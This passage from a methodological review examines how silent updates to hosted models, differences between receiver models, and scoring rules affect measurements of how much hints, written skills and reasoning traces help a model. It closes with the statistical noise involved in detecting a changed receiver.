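Some of OpenAI's API responses contain a clue to changes on its servers in a field called `system_fingerprint`, which OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these identifiers under six model names between March 11 and May 10, 2026. For each name, they kept the prompt, the account and all request settings the same, with the temperature at zero.

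| Model name | Share of the most common identifier | Distinct identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | 7.2% | 223 |

Four of the six names are dated snapshots, and even the most stable of them returned 37 identifiers in two months. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 identifiers with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two, as expected if it pointed to the August version throughout. So the identifiers contain some information about which model is running.

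Because the requests never changed, Ristea and Mavroudis attribute the variation to OpenAI. They conclude that the field cannot serve as a stable reference for an evaluation. However, a new identifier shows only that the serving configuration changed. The study does not compare the answers, and OpenAI does not document exactly what the identifier covers. Many of the 223 configurations could differ only in hardware or minor software updates and give practically the same results.

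It would also be impractical to repeat an experiment using only responses with matching identifiers. If the most common identifier accounts for 7.2% of responses, two responses picked at random from the whole period have at most a 7.2% chance of matching. OpenAI has marked the identifier field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API. Without it, an experimenter has to infer a change by running statistical tests on the answers themselves.

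### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined how well providers document such changes. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about each of nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with an average of 16.4 out of 37. The scores measure what an outsider can find in public documents and ordinary API responses, so a low score does not mean a company changes its models more often.

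All nine companies put dates or version numbers in their model names. Five document a name that users can pin to one version, and only two publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

Over nineteen months, the model behind DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` alias changed across ten releases. DeepSeek documented each one, so a reader who knows the date of an experiment can look up which release was current. If a paper gives only the alias, the receiving model could be any of the ten.

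Eight of the nine companies keep a public changelog, but these cover new models and prices much better than changes to existing models. The paper gives two counts of the companies that describe behavior changes in particular versions, four in its text and three in the score beside it. Only two companies flag changes relevant to safety, such as a new refusal policy. A laboratory that reads the changelog would therefore learn of most new models but could easily miss an update that makes its receiver refuse more hints.

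A single rater assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the cited evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently, so it is unknown how often a second rater would have disagreed. The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact ranking. OpenAI leads Cohere by one point, but comes second when the totals are adjusted for questions that do not apply.

None of the nine providers gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering an API request is the one described in a published evaluation. The model name in the response is only the provider's claim. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the report doesn't identify which snapshot produced which result. Anthropic comes closest, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations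 used the final released snapshot. But some of the report's figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions. Published results are therefore a poor substitute for measuring a receiver's baseline directly.

Stronger guarantees are technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code that is computed from the files and changes if they change. Ristea and Mavroudis propose that providers run models inside protected hardware that signs each answer along with a record of the weights and serving configuration. An outsider could then check the record without seeing the weights. The scheme would require the provider's cooperation and considerable engineering, and the outsider would still have to trust the provider to set it up honestly.

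Contracts can also hinder independent checks. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it, prohibiting use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, the restriction comes from clauses against building competing products, which a company could interpret as covering benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That dispute was between direct competitors, so it is weak evidence of how these five companies would treat a university group measuring the usefulness of hints.

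## How the size of the gain differs between receivers

The most direct way to measure how a changing receiver affects a usefulness score would be to score a fixed set of hints on a hosted model and score them again months later under the same model name. None of the papers cited here does this. The closest is Chen and colleagues' comparison of two GPT-4 versions, in which the gain from a general instruction to think step by step almost disappeared.

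Most of the evidence comes from studies that give different models the same or similar help at about the same time. They show how much the gain can change when one model replaces another, as happens when a provider retires a receiver or points an alias at its successor. Updates to a model that keeps its name may have smaller effects, which these studies do not measure.

### Advice trained on one receiver and given to another

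Asawa and colleagues trained their advisor, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning on the results of a receiver that never changed. They estimate that a typical run needs 32,000 calls to the receiver, which would cost thousands of dollars with one of the strongest commercial models. They therefore trained the advisor with cheap receivers, then used it with stronger ones.

One task is to translate Kalamang, a language with very little available text, into English. The score, chrF, measures how closely the characters of a translation match those of a reference translation, and a human expert scores 51.6. In the other task, the receiver calculates a person's tax or refund from their tax details and the complete filing instructions.

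| Task | Receiver | Alone | With advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang (chrF) | GPT-4o mini, used in training | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 |
| Kalamang (chrF) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 |
| Kalamang (chrF) | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 |
| Taxes (% correct) | GPT-4.1 mini, used in training | 64.8 | 76.8 | 12.0 |
| Taxes (% correct) | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 | 18.4 |

On Kalamang, receivers with higher baseline scores gain less from advice. GPT-5 alone translates slightly better than GPT-4o mini does with advice, and Asawa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had filled most of the knowledge gap by itself. With advice, all three receivers score within three points of each other. The advice may have contained much of the translation, which the receivers mostly copied, or all three may have been close to the best translation that the supplied examples allow. GPT-5's small gain was statistically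 significant on the 50 test examples (p ≈ 0.03).

On taxes, the two receivers start from nearly the same baseline, so headroom cannot explain the difference in their gains. The advice closed 34% of GPT-4.1 mini's headroom and 56% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 must therefore have corrected more of its errors or changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Since the task supplies all the rules, wrong answers probably come from misapplying them, and a stronger model may be better at acting on a correction.

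The tax test had only 25 questions, so each is worth 4 points. The two gains differ by 6.4 points, or 1.6 questions, which is weak evidence that the stronger receiver really gained more. The receivers also got different advice, because the advisor read each one's first attempt before writing. The gain also includes any benefit from trying again, though a second attempt does not always help. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0% with advice from the untrained advisor.

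Training on one receiver could also make the advice less suitable for others. Asawa and colleagues say that an advisor naturally gives the most help to the model it trained with, which fits the Kalamang results but not the tax results. In *Recon*, Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) found something similar with explanations of why a person said something. They kept those that best helped one model reconstruct the person's words. These explanations also helped other models, but the size of the benefit depended on which model selected them and which model used them.

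Whether a stronger receiver gains more than a weaker one can also depend on the unit. In a third task, the advisor helped coding agents resolve 49 software issues in fewer steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 19.1 steps to 14.4, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 31.7 to 26.3. Gemini 3 Pro, the stronger receiver, saved more steps (5.4 against 4.7) but a smaller share of its total (17% against 24.6%). The paper's abstract gives the 24.6% figure for Gemini 3 Pro, but according to the paper's step counts, it is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

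### The same written skills for many receivers

Written skills allow a cleaner comparison of receivers because each one gets the same files. People write many of these files, so the studies provide more evidence about receivers than about which models make good senders.

*SkillsBench* contains 87 tasks in eight fields, including cybersecurity and finance, which Li and colleagues selected from 400 proposed by 142 contributors. Each task has its own isolated environment and an automatic test of the result. The skills must teach how to solve a type of problem without giving away the answer, and the task does not mention them, so the agent has to find them among its files. Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. Every configuration attempted each task three times with the skills and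 three times without them.

On average, the skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. This probably overstates the gain from an arbitrary skill, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference.

The gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest receiver, to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, whose baseline was close to the average. The correlation between baseline and gain across the 18 configurations, calculated from the published results, is almost exactly zero. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it is about −0.3, which indicates a weak tendency for stronger receivers to gain less.

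The harness also affects the gain. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness, although its baseline was about the same in both. Reporting only the model therefore leaves out part of the receiver, and an update to the harness could change the score even if the model stays the same.

*SkillsBench* also shows that upgrading a model can raise or lower the gain. It tested successive versions of two models, all in OpenHands. The gain fell from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, as an earlier section described. For MiniMax's models, it rose from 16.8 points for M2.7 to 23.3 for M3, even though the baseline also rose, from 18.1% to 29.7%. M3 had less room to improve and still gained more, so it must have responded better to the skills.

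### Do smaller models gain more?

Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, tested 19 combinations of model and harness on about 1,000 tasks generated automatically from about 500 published skills. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave each result two scores out of 100, one for reaching the goal and one for following the skill's instructions. The overall score is the average of the two, so these gains are in points of a judge's score, not in tasks solved.

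The skills raised every model's overall score, by 5.5 to 22.1 points. Shaposhnikov and colleagues conclude that smaller models generally gain more, but this holds only within some model families. GPT-5.4 nano gained 18.9 points, GPT-5.4 mini 14.8 and the full GPT-5.4 13.9, whereas DeepSeek V4 Flash gained less than the larger V4 Pro (16.5 against 18.4). Nemotron 3 Nano had the lowest baseline and gained the least, 5.5 points, which suggests that a model can be too weak to use the skills well.

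Most of the gain comes from the score for following instructions. Opus 4.8 already scored 93.3 for reaching the goal without the skill, so the skill had little room to improve that score and raised it by 4.2 points. The score for following the skill's instructions rose by 28.2 points. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that some increase is built into this measure, because an agent without the skill can match the skill's particular preferences only by chance or from general knowledge. They work at Tessl, which runs a registry of skills, but the low gains for several models show that the method does not guarantee a flattering result.

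They also tested both versions of Opus, and the gain fell from 18.1 points for 4.7 to 16.2 for 4.8. The gain also fell in *SkillsBench*, but here the fall is explained by 4.8 having less room to improve, since the skills closed about 70% of the distance to a perfect score for both versions.

A model that gains little in one study may gain a lot in another. Shaposhnikov and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, gained only 7.1 points, and they conclude that it did not use the skills properly. In *SkillsBench* it gained 20.6 points, more than the average. The two studies used different skills, harnesses and scoring, so a low gain in one does not show that a model is generally bad at using skills.

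### High baselines and small gains

In *SKILLS*, Brett (2026) tested skills for running a telecommunications network, such as creating incident reports and ranking faults. An agent passed a scenario only if it used the right tools, gave the right information and left the database in the right state. Brett ran seven model setups once on each of 37 scenarios, with and without the skill.

The setup with the highest baseline, GLM-5 Turbo at 73.0%, gained only 5.4 points. The three with baselines below 60% each gained 18.9 points, and the remaining three gained between 10.8 and 13.5. Brett calls this pattern "baseline-lift compression". Each scenario is worth 2.7 points, so these gains represent small numbers of scenarios, only two for GLM-5 Turbo.

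Two of the seven setups used the same model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 120B. In one of them, Brett added an instruction to call tools directly and skip repeated checks. This raised the baseline from 59.5% to 67.6%, and the gain from the skill fell from 18.9 points to 10.8. With the skill, both setups passed 29 of the 37 scenarios. If a provider made a similar change to its system prompt, the skill would appear to have lost almost half its value, although the model with the skill would perform as before.

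The gain also depends on the type of task. Nine scenarios required rules that appear only in the skill, such as how heavily to weight different classes of customer. On these, GLM-5 Turbo's pass rate rose from 56% to 89%, and MiniMax M2.5 gained as much from a lower baseline. A strong receiver can therefore still depend on the skill for information it cannot get elsewhere, even when its average gain is small. However, the breakdown by difficulty differs from the overall totals by up to two scenarios for some models. Brett also refined the skills using results from the same scenarios, which may have inflated the gains.

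A small gain can also occur when there is plenty of room for improvement. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested nine models on investment tasks such as choosing a portfolio and scored each answer from 0 to 1. The same skills raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.330 to 0.735, but raised the newer GPT-5.4's score only from 0.430 to 0.520. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 would have reduced both the gain and the score achieved with skills.

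When Bek and colleagues repeated the comparison in a second harness, GPT-4.1 again gained more than GPT-5.4 (0.414 against 0.252). Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain rose from 0.125 in the first harness to 0.490 in the second. Part of that difference may come from the mix of tasks, because the second harness's runs with skills covered more tasks than its runs without. In both harnesses, the runs without skills also lacked the specialised financial tools, so these gains reflect the combined effect of the written instructions and the tools.

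### When stronger receivers gain more

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForgeBench*, found a pattern that looks like the opposite of Brett's. They tested eight models in the same harness on 842 tasks, each with a checklist of requirements for the result. They scored the same runs in two ways. The loose score is the share of requirements that the agent met, averaged over tasks. The strict score is the share of tasks on which the agent met every requirement.

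| Receiver | Loose score alone | Loose gain | Strict score alone | Strict gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.8% | 5.9 | 21.7% | 19.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.9% | 7.2 | 20.0% | 16.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.3% | 6.2 | 15.0% | 13.5 |
| Hy3 | 73.9% | 7.0 | 14.0% | 13.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.2% | 5.9 | 11.2% | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.8% | 7.4 | 8.9% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.6% | 5.1 | 5.3% | 8.0 |
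| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.3% | 5.7 | 6.8% | 5.8 |

All eight receivers gained similar amounts on the loose score, from 5.1 to 7.4 points, and the gain correlated only moderately with the baseline (r = 0.45). On the strict score, the gains ranged from 5.8 to 19.2 points and correlated strongly with the baseline (r = 0.95 for the loose baseline and 0.97 for the strict one).

A simple calculation shows how one set of runs can produce both patterns. Suppose every task has eight requirements and a receiver meets each one independently with probability p. The loose score is p, and the strict score is p⁸, because all eight must be met. If a skill raises p from 0.64 to 0.70, the strict score rises from 2.8% to 5.8%, a gain of 3 points. If it raises p from 0.80 to 0.86, the strict score rises from 16.8% to 29.9%, a gain of 13 points. The loose score rises by 6 points in both cases, but the strict score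 rises more for the stronger receiver because it was already closer to meeting all eight requirements.

Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger models are much better at turning guidance into fully correct work. That accurately describes the strict scores, but those models may not respond more to the skill. Given the actual loose scores of Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, the same formula predicts that Opus's strict gain will be about 4.5 times Haiku's. The measured ratio was 3.3, so the scoring rule alone could produce a difference at least as large as the one they found. Real requirements are not independent, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

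If the scoring rule is responsible, the difference between receivers should be smaller on short checklists. The results broadly fit this prediction. On tasks with at most five requirements, Opus gained 22.6 points and Haiku 11.2, a ratio of about two. On tasks with ten or more, Opus gained 16.6 and Haiku 3.7, a ratio of about 4.5. The ratio does not rise smoothly with checklist length, and each group contains only 108 to 198 tasks.

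The choice of judge also affects the strict gains. GPT-5.5 graded the main results. When Li, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same work on 50 of the tasks, Opus's strict gain fell from 24 points to 18, while GLM-5.2's rose from 16 to 18. The ranking of the models' scores did not change, but Opus no longer gained more than GLM. Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, so these changes could partly reflect chance.

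The strict gain cannot keep growing as receivers improve. In the model with eight requirements, a receiver that meets 98% of them without help already completes 85% of the tasks, so it can gain at most 15 points. As a receiver improves, its gain from the same skill would therefore rise at first and then fall.

This could reconcile *SkillForgeBench* with Brett's results, because Brett also counts a scenario only if everything is right. The receivers in *SkillForgeBench* had strict baselines of 5% to 22%, a range where gains tend to grow with ability. Brett's had baselines of 43% to 73%, where the limited room for improvement starts to restrict gains. In *SkillsBench*, which also scores tasks as pass or fail, the baselines lay mostly between these two ranges, and the correlation between baseline and gain was close to zero. The three studies used different tasks and skills, so a proper test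 would run the same tasks on receivers ranging from very weak to very strong.

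## Whether rankings of senders survive a change of receiver

A laboratory testing which of two models writes better hints can accept a new receiver that lowers both scores, as long as the better sender still scores higher.

### What can change the order

A sender's score on a given receiver can be split into four parts:

score = overall average + sender effect + receiver effect + interaction

The sender effect is how far a sender's average over all receivers lies above or below the overall average. The receiver effect is defined the same way, using the receiver's average over all senders. The interaction is the remainder, which is how much better or worse a sender does with a particular receiver than their two averages predict.

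Subtracting one sender's score from another's on the same receiver cancels the overall average and the receiver effect. A new receiver that adds or removes the same number of points for every sender therefore leaves the order unchanged. Only an interaction between sender and receiver can change the order, and many interactions don't. For example, a receiver that halves every gain shrinks the differences between senders but keeps their order.

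A change in baseline accuracy is enough to reverse an order. Suppose sender A writes bold hints that repair 60% of the receiver's failures and spoil 10% of its successes, while sender B writes cautious ones that repair 45% and spoil 2%. If these rates stay fixed, the formula for the gain gives these scores:

| Baseline accuracy | Gain from A (points) | Gain from B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32 | 26 |
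| 65% | about 14.5 | about 14.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 7 |
| 90% | −3 | 3 |

Sender A repairs 15 percentage points more than sender B of the tasks that the receiver fails alone, but it also harms 8 points more of the tasks that the receiver solves alone. These differences cancel when 0.15 × (1 − b) = 0.08 × b, where the baseline b is the share of tasks that the receiver solves alone, which gives b ≈ 65%. If A had a higher repair rate than B and no higher harm rate, a change in the baseline alone could not put B ahead.

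Kawada and Kellis provide some experimental support for this mechanism. In their tests with proposed answers, the more likely a model was to solve an item alone, the more reliable a source had to be before it helped. According to their fitted curves, even a fairly reliable source harms a model on items that are easy for it, though it helps on hard ones. They compared items of different difficulty, not rival senders, so extending the result to sender rankings is an inference.

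Receivers may also need different kinds of advice. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) compared two fixed receivers, labelled Q4 and Q38, on a search task. Suggestions for targeted searches helped Q4, while Q38 gained more from advice to answer with the evidence it already had. A sender that mostly proposes further searches would probably rank higher on Q4 than on Q38.

### Receivers that barely agree

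Aggarwal and colleagues directly measured how well receivers agree about senders. Seven open-weight receivers, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, read complete traces from four senders on benchmarks of arithmetic (GSM8K and SVAMP), science (ARC) and commonsense (CommonsenseQA). The researchers kept only the questions that all four senders answered correctly, so wrong answers could not lower a sender's ranking. Their usefulness measure, Correctability, is the repair rate on those questions.

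On GSM8K, the receivers' average repair rates ranged from 48.9% for Falcon3-10B to 99.2% for Llama-3.1-70B, while the senders' averages differed by only 6 points.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Rankings of receivers by how much they benefit were similar across senders (τ = 0.67), but rankings of senders by how much they help had little in common across receivers (τ = 0.13). At τ = 0.13, about 57% of the pairs of senders are in the same order for two receivers, compared with 50% by chance.

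Such low agreement could reflect a real interaction between sender and receiver, but senders this close together can also change places by chance. Nearly all of Llama-3.1-70B's 529 GSM8K failures were repaired, so its ranking of the four senders depends on about 17 unrepaired cases across all four. It failed only 31 of the science questions when working alone. If two senders would repair 66% and 60% of such failures in the long run, a test on 31 failures would rank them in the wrong order roughly three times in ten, assuming their results are independent.

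Each receiver's ranking of the senders is also based only on the questions that receiver failed. The 31 science questions that Llama-3.1-70B failed are presumably harder than the 233 that Gemma2-2B failed, and a sender that is good at explaining easy questions may not be the best on hard ones.

One receiver, Gemma3-12B, probably distorts the results. Its very low unaided score on the science questions suggests that the grading program could not parse its answers. If so, its 95% repair rate mostly reflects traces that showed it the expected format. That rate is the top of the 50-point spread between receivers on ARC.

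The paper is inconsistent about how much the senders' repair rates differ. The text gives a range of 17 points on ARC, from 53.8% for Phi4-Reasoning to 70.4% for DeepSeek-R1, and 12 points on CommonsenseQA, but the table of results by sender gives about 10 points for each. Gemma3-12B's results as a receiver may explain the inconsistency. The text seems to weight the seven receivers equally, while the table seems to pool all the failed questions, which would give Gemma3-12B about half the weight. It repaired nearly all its failures on ARC, so pooling would bring the senders' averages closer together there. In both sets of figures, the receivers differ roughly three times as much as the senders, or more.

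Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the experiment on newly generated questions in the same styles, in case the models had memorised the benchmarks. Average repair rates were similar, at 71% to 78% on the new questions and 64% to 74% on the originals. Each new set had only 250 questions, and several receivers solved most of them alone, so the sets are too small to settle how the senders rank.

### Receivers that mostly agree

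Roytburg and colleagues found much closer agreement. Each of 12 open-weight senders produced one trace for each of 7,033 problems, giving 84,396 traces. The problems covered competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic questions from law-school admissions tests (LSAT). Only traces that reached the right answer were scored. The receivers saw increasingly long portions of each trace, and the sender's score is the receivers' accuracy averaged over the length of the trace.

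This score averages aided accuracy without subtracting a baseline. If every sender is scored on the same problems, this doesn't affect the ranking of senders on a given receiver, because subtracting the baseline would lower every score by the same amount. However, one passage in the paper limits the comparison to problems that all the senders solved, while the definition of the score uses each sender's own correct traces. Under that definition, less accurate senders would tend to be scored on easier problems, which would tend to raise their scores on every receiver. Rankings would then agree across receivers more than the quality of the traces justifies.

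Roytburg and colleagues used Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B as the main receivers and added the somewhat larger OLMo-3-7B as a check. The Spearman correlation between two receivers' rankings of the senders averaged 0.86 over the three pairs of receivers and three sets of problems, and never fell below about 0.80. Rankings from different sets of problems agreed slightly less, averaging 0.81, so changing the receiver disturbed the order no more than changing the tasks did. Individual estimates are imprecise because there were only 12 senders. On MATH, the correlation between Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B is 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.92.

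They also tried stronger receivers on a subset of 151 MATH problems. The second column below compares each receiver's unaided accuracy with the average of Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B.

| Receiver | Unaided accuracy | Scores of the 12 senders | Rank correlation with Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | (reference) | 49% to 75% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.9 points higher | 71% to 96% | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.1 points higher | 62% to 85% | 0.92 |
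| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 63.8 points higher | 83% to 98% | 0.74 |

The order of the senders stayed broadly the same when the receiver changed, even though the worst sender scored higher with Qwen3-4B as the receiver than the best one did with Phi-3-Mini. On GPQA and LSAT, the rankings from stronger receivers correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at 0.81 to 0.93.

Unreadable answers did not substantially change these rankings. When the grader could not extract an answer from a receiver's response, Roytburg and colleagues prompted the receiver again for just the answer. Llama-3.2-1B needed this second prompt in about 98% of cases on GPQA and LSAT. Even after the second prompt, Phi-3-Mini gave no readable answer in about 15% of LSAT cases, but excluding those cases barely changed its LSAT ranking of the senders (correlation 0.94).

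The scoring rule affected the ranking of senders more than the choice of receiver did. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first on MATH when the score counted every portion of a trace, but sixth when it counted only the portions before the answer first appeared. On GPQA it fell from second to ninth. The two GPQA rankings correlate at 0.61, which is lower than the correlation for any change of receiver in the study.

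### Why the two studies differ

The two studies used different measures of agreement, and Spearman's correlation is usually larger than Kendall's τ on the same data. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.86 corresponds to a τ of about 0.67, which is still far above 0.13. At a τ of 0.67, about five pairs of senders in six are in the same order.

The most likely explanation is the size of the gaps between senders. In the study by Roytburg and colleagues, the best and worst senders differed by 26 points on MATH, 20 on GPQA and 16 on LSAT. To reverse a gap of that size, a receiver would have to perform much better with the weaker sender than other receivers do. In the study by Aggarwal and colleagues, the 6-point spread on GSM8K covers all four senders, so neighbouring ones can be only a point or two apart. Close senders could also change order in the larger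 study, despite its high correlation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B differ by a tenth of a point on LSAT, and a new receiver could easily reverse their order.

The choice of questions and text may have added to the contrast. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave traces from three senders to four weaker receivers, all open-weight models trained to reason. With complete traces, the receivers' accuracy was on average within 0.2 points of the sender's on AIME mathematics problems, 0.5 points on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test and 3.6 points on ZebraLogic puzzles. A receiver that reproduces the sender's answers this closely will rank senders by their own accuracy. That ranking should survive almost any change of receiver, but an experimenter could get it by measuring the senders' accuracy directly.

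Aggarwal and colleagues kept only questions that every sender answered correctly, which removed differences in sender accuracy from their comparison. The comparison then measures how well each receiver follows a correct trace, and on this the four senders were nearly equal. Senders can differ more when traces are partial, because some state the decisive steps earlier than others.

How much the receiver matters with partial traces depends on the task. When Cheng and colleagues cut traces short and made four receivers answer immediately, the receivers' results on AIME were almost identical. A receiver's first correct answer came after the trace had stated that answer in 94.5% of cases. On MMLU-Pro, the receivers differed from the start, and 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. Knowledge questions like these therefore leave more room for differences between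 senders to depend on the receiver.

The receivers in the study by Roytburg and colleagues were also more alike. Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B each solve 20% to 27% of the problems alone, depending on the set, whereas the receivers used by Aggarwal and colleagues each failed between 22 and 707 of 757 ARC questions alone. But similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the rankings also held up fairly well on receivers more than 50 points stronger.

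Neither result is a good test of the reversal caused by a rising baseline. That reversal requires a sender that repairs more wrong answers but also harms more correct ones, and correct traces seldom give a receiver reason to abandon a correct answer. Aggarwal and colleagues report a harm rate only for traces that the senders had deliberately corrupted.

Roytburg and colleagues separately scored traces that had reached a wrong answer. Receivers did much worse with these, but the senders whose correct traces helped most also tended to leave receivers with the highest accuracy when their traces were wrong (rank correlations from 0.64 to 0.81). The more helpful senders in this group did not seem to do more harm when they were wrong, which makes a reversal less likely. The comparison is indirect because the wrong traces necessarily come from different problems than the correct ones.

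### Models from the same family

Changing to a receiver from another model family can favour some senders. Four of the 12 senders that Roytburg and colleagues tested were built on Qwen models. When Qwen2.5-14B replaced Phi-3-Mini as the receiver on MATH, those four senders' scores rose by an average of 33 points, while the other eight senders' scores rose by 24. The Qwen-based senders moved up the rankings by an average of two places on MATH, one on GPQA and half a place on LSAT.

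*CoT-X* (2025) found a similar pattern among eight variants of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, each used as both sender and receiver. Reasoning transferred best within a family. Between families, Qwen3 models used DeepSeek-R1's traces better than DeepSeek-R1 models used Qwen3's.

A 9-point advantage is larger than the gap between many senders that are next to each other in the ranking. A study that compares a Qwen sender with one that has a similar score should therefore check the result on a receiver from neither sender's family.

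### Averaging over several receivers

Averaging over several receivers makes a ranking of senders depend less on any one of them. *Teach2Eval* (2025) scores a sender by how much its guidance changes the accuracy of a group of weak receivers, each weighted equally. With five receivers, replacing one shifts a sender's average by a fifth of the difference between its scores with the old and new receivers. The ranking can still change if the senders' averages are close or if several receivers change at once.

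The first version of Aggarwal and colleagues' paper, *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, also averaged over groups of receivers and reached a more optimistic conclusion than the later version. It used five benchmarks and ten small receivers, split into a stronger five and a weaker five. On every benchmark, the four senders ranked in the same order with the stronger five as with all ten, which Aggarwal and colleagues took as evidence that rankings are stable. But the ten include the stronger five, so some of that agreement is automatic.

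Comparing the five stronger receivers with the five weaker ones is a fairer test. The published scores give an average τ of about 0.53, which is moderate agreement, but τ is −0.33 on the StrategyQA benchmark. Phi4-Reasoning ranked first there with the stronger receivers and last with the weaker ones, although the weaker receivers' scores for all four senders were within 2 points of each other. The first version also used a different score, which summed the failures that correct traces repaired and the correct answers that corrupted traces overturned, so its higher agreement can't be attributed to averaging alone.

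### What this implies for a hosted receiver

Neither Aggarwal and colleagues nor Roytburg and colleagues used a hosted receiver or compared successive versions of one. An update to a hosted model will probably change it less than replacing Phi-3-Mini with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so a large gap between two senders should usually survive. A ranking is less certain to survive an update that affects one sender's texts more than another's. For example, if a new safety classifier blocks hints that contain direct commands, a sender that writes in that style could fall from first place to last without any change in the quality of its hints.

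A laboratory can check whether its ranking survives a change of receiver by keeping some outputs from every sender as anchor texts and scoring them again on the new receiver. If the old receiver is no longer available, the laboratory can compare the new scores with the ones it stored.

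## Telling a changed receiver from random variation

Suppose a laboratory scores a set of hints in March and finds a gain of 10 points. In September it sends the same hints to the same model name and finds a gain of 5. The receiver may have changed, but a model whose answers vary between calls would produce some difference even without a change.

### The noise in a gain

Suppose the test has 400 tasks. The receiver attempts each task once without the hint and once with it, and gets 60% right alone and 70% with hints. The standard error of a result is the typical distance between the measured value and the value that endless repetition would give. For an accuracy p on n tasks, its square is p(1 − p)/n. If the two conditions are independent, the squares add:

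standard error of the gain = √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 400] ≈ 3.4 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. Comparing March with September means subtracting one gain from another, which raises the standard error to 3.4 × √2, or about 4.8 points. The two gains must therefore differ by about 9 points to be distinguishable at the 95% level, so a fall from 10 points to 5 could easily be due to chance.

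The test would miss even a true 9-point change about half the time, because chance would push the measured change below the threshold. Kaplan uses a stricter standard, the change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Here that is about 13 points, more than the whole gain.

Testing each date separately is also misleading. The gains of 10 points in March and 5 points in September differ by only about one standard error, yet only the March gain is significantly above zero, which might suggest that the hints have stopped working.

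### Pairing tasks and repeating runs

A task that is hard without the hint is often hard with it, so comparing aided and unaided results task by task removes some of the noise. The formula above doesn't account for this because it treats the two sets of results as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparison whenever two sets of results share the same questions. If the hints turn failure into success on 22% of the 400 tasks and success into failure on 12%, the paired standard error is √[(0.22 + 0.12 − 0.10²)/400], or 2.9 points instead of 3.4.

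Repeated runs reduce the noise much further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks, from prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same task differently. If the laboratory uses the same tasks and hints on both dates and the receiver has not changed, the data noise cancels and only prediction noise remains, which averaging over runs reduces.

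The improvement depends on how much of the variance comes from prediction noise. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 1, that share is two thirds for a single run. The table applies the same share to the 400 tasks.

| Comparison of two dates | Calls to the receiver | Difference needed at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| One run, results treated as independent | 1,600 | 9.3 points |
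| One run, paired by task | 1,600 | 7.6 points |
| Four runs, paired by task | 6,400 | 3.8 points |
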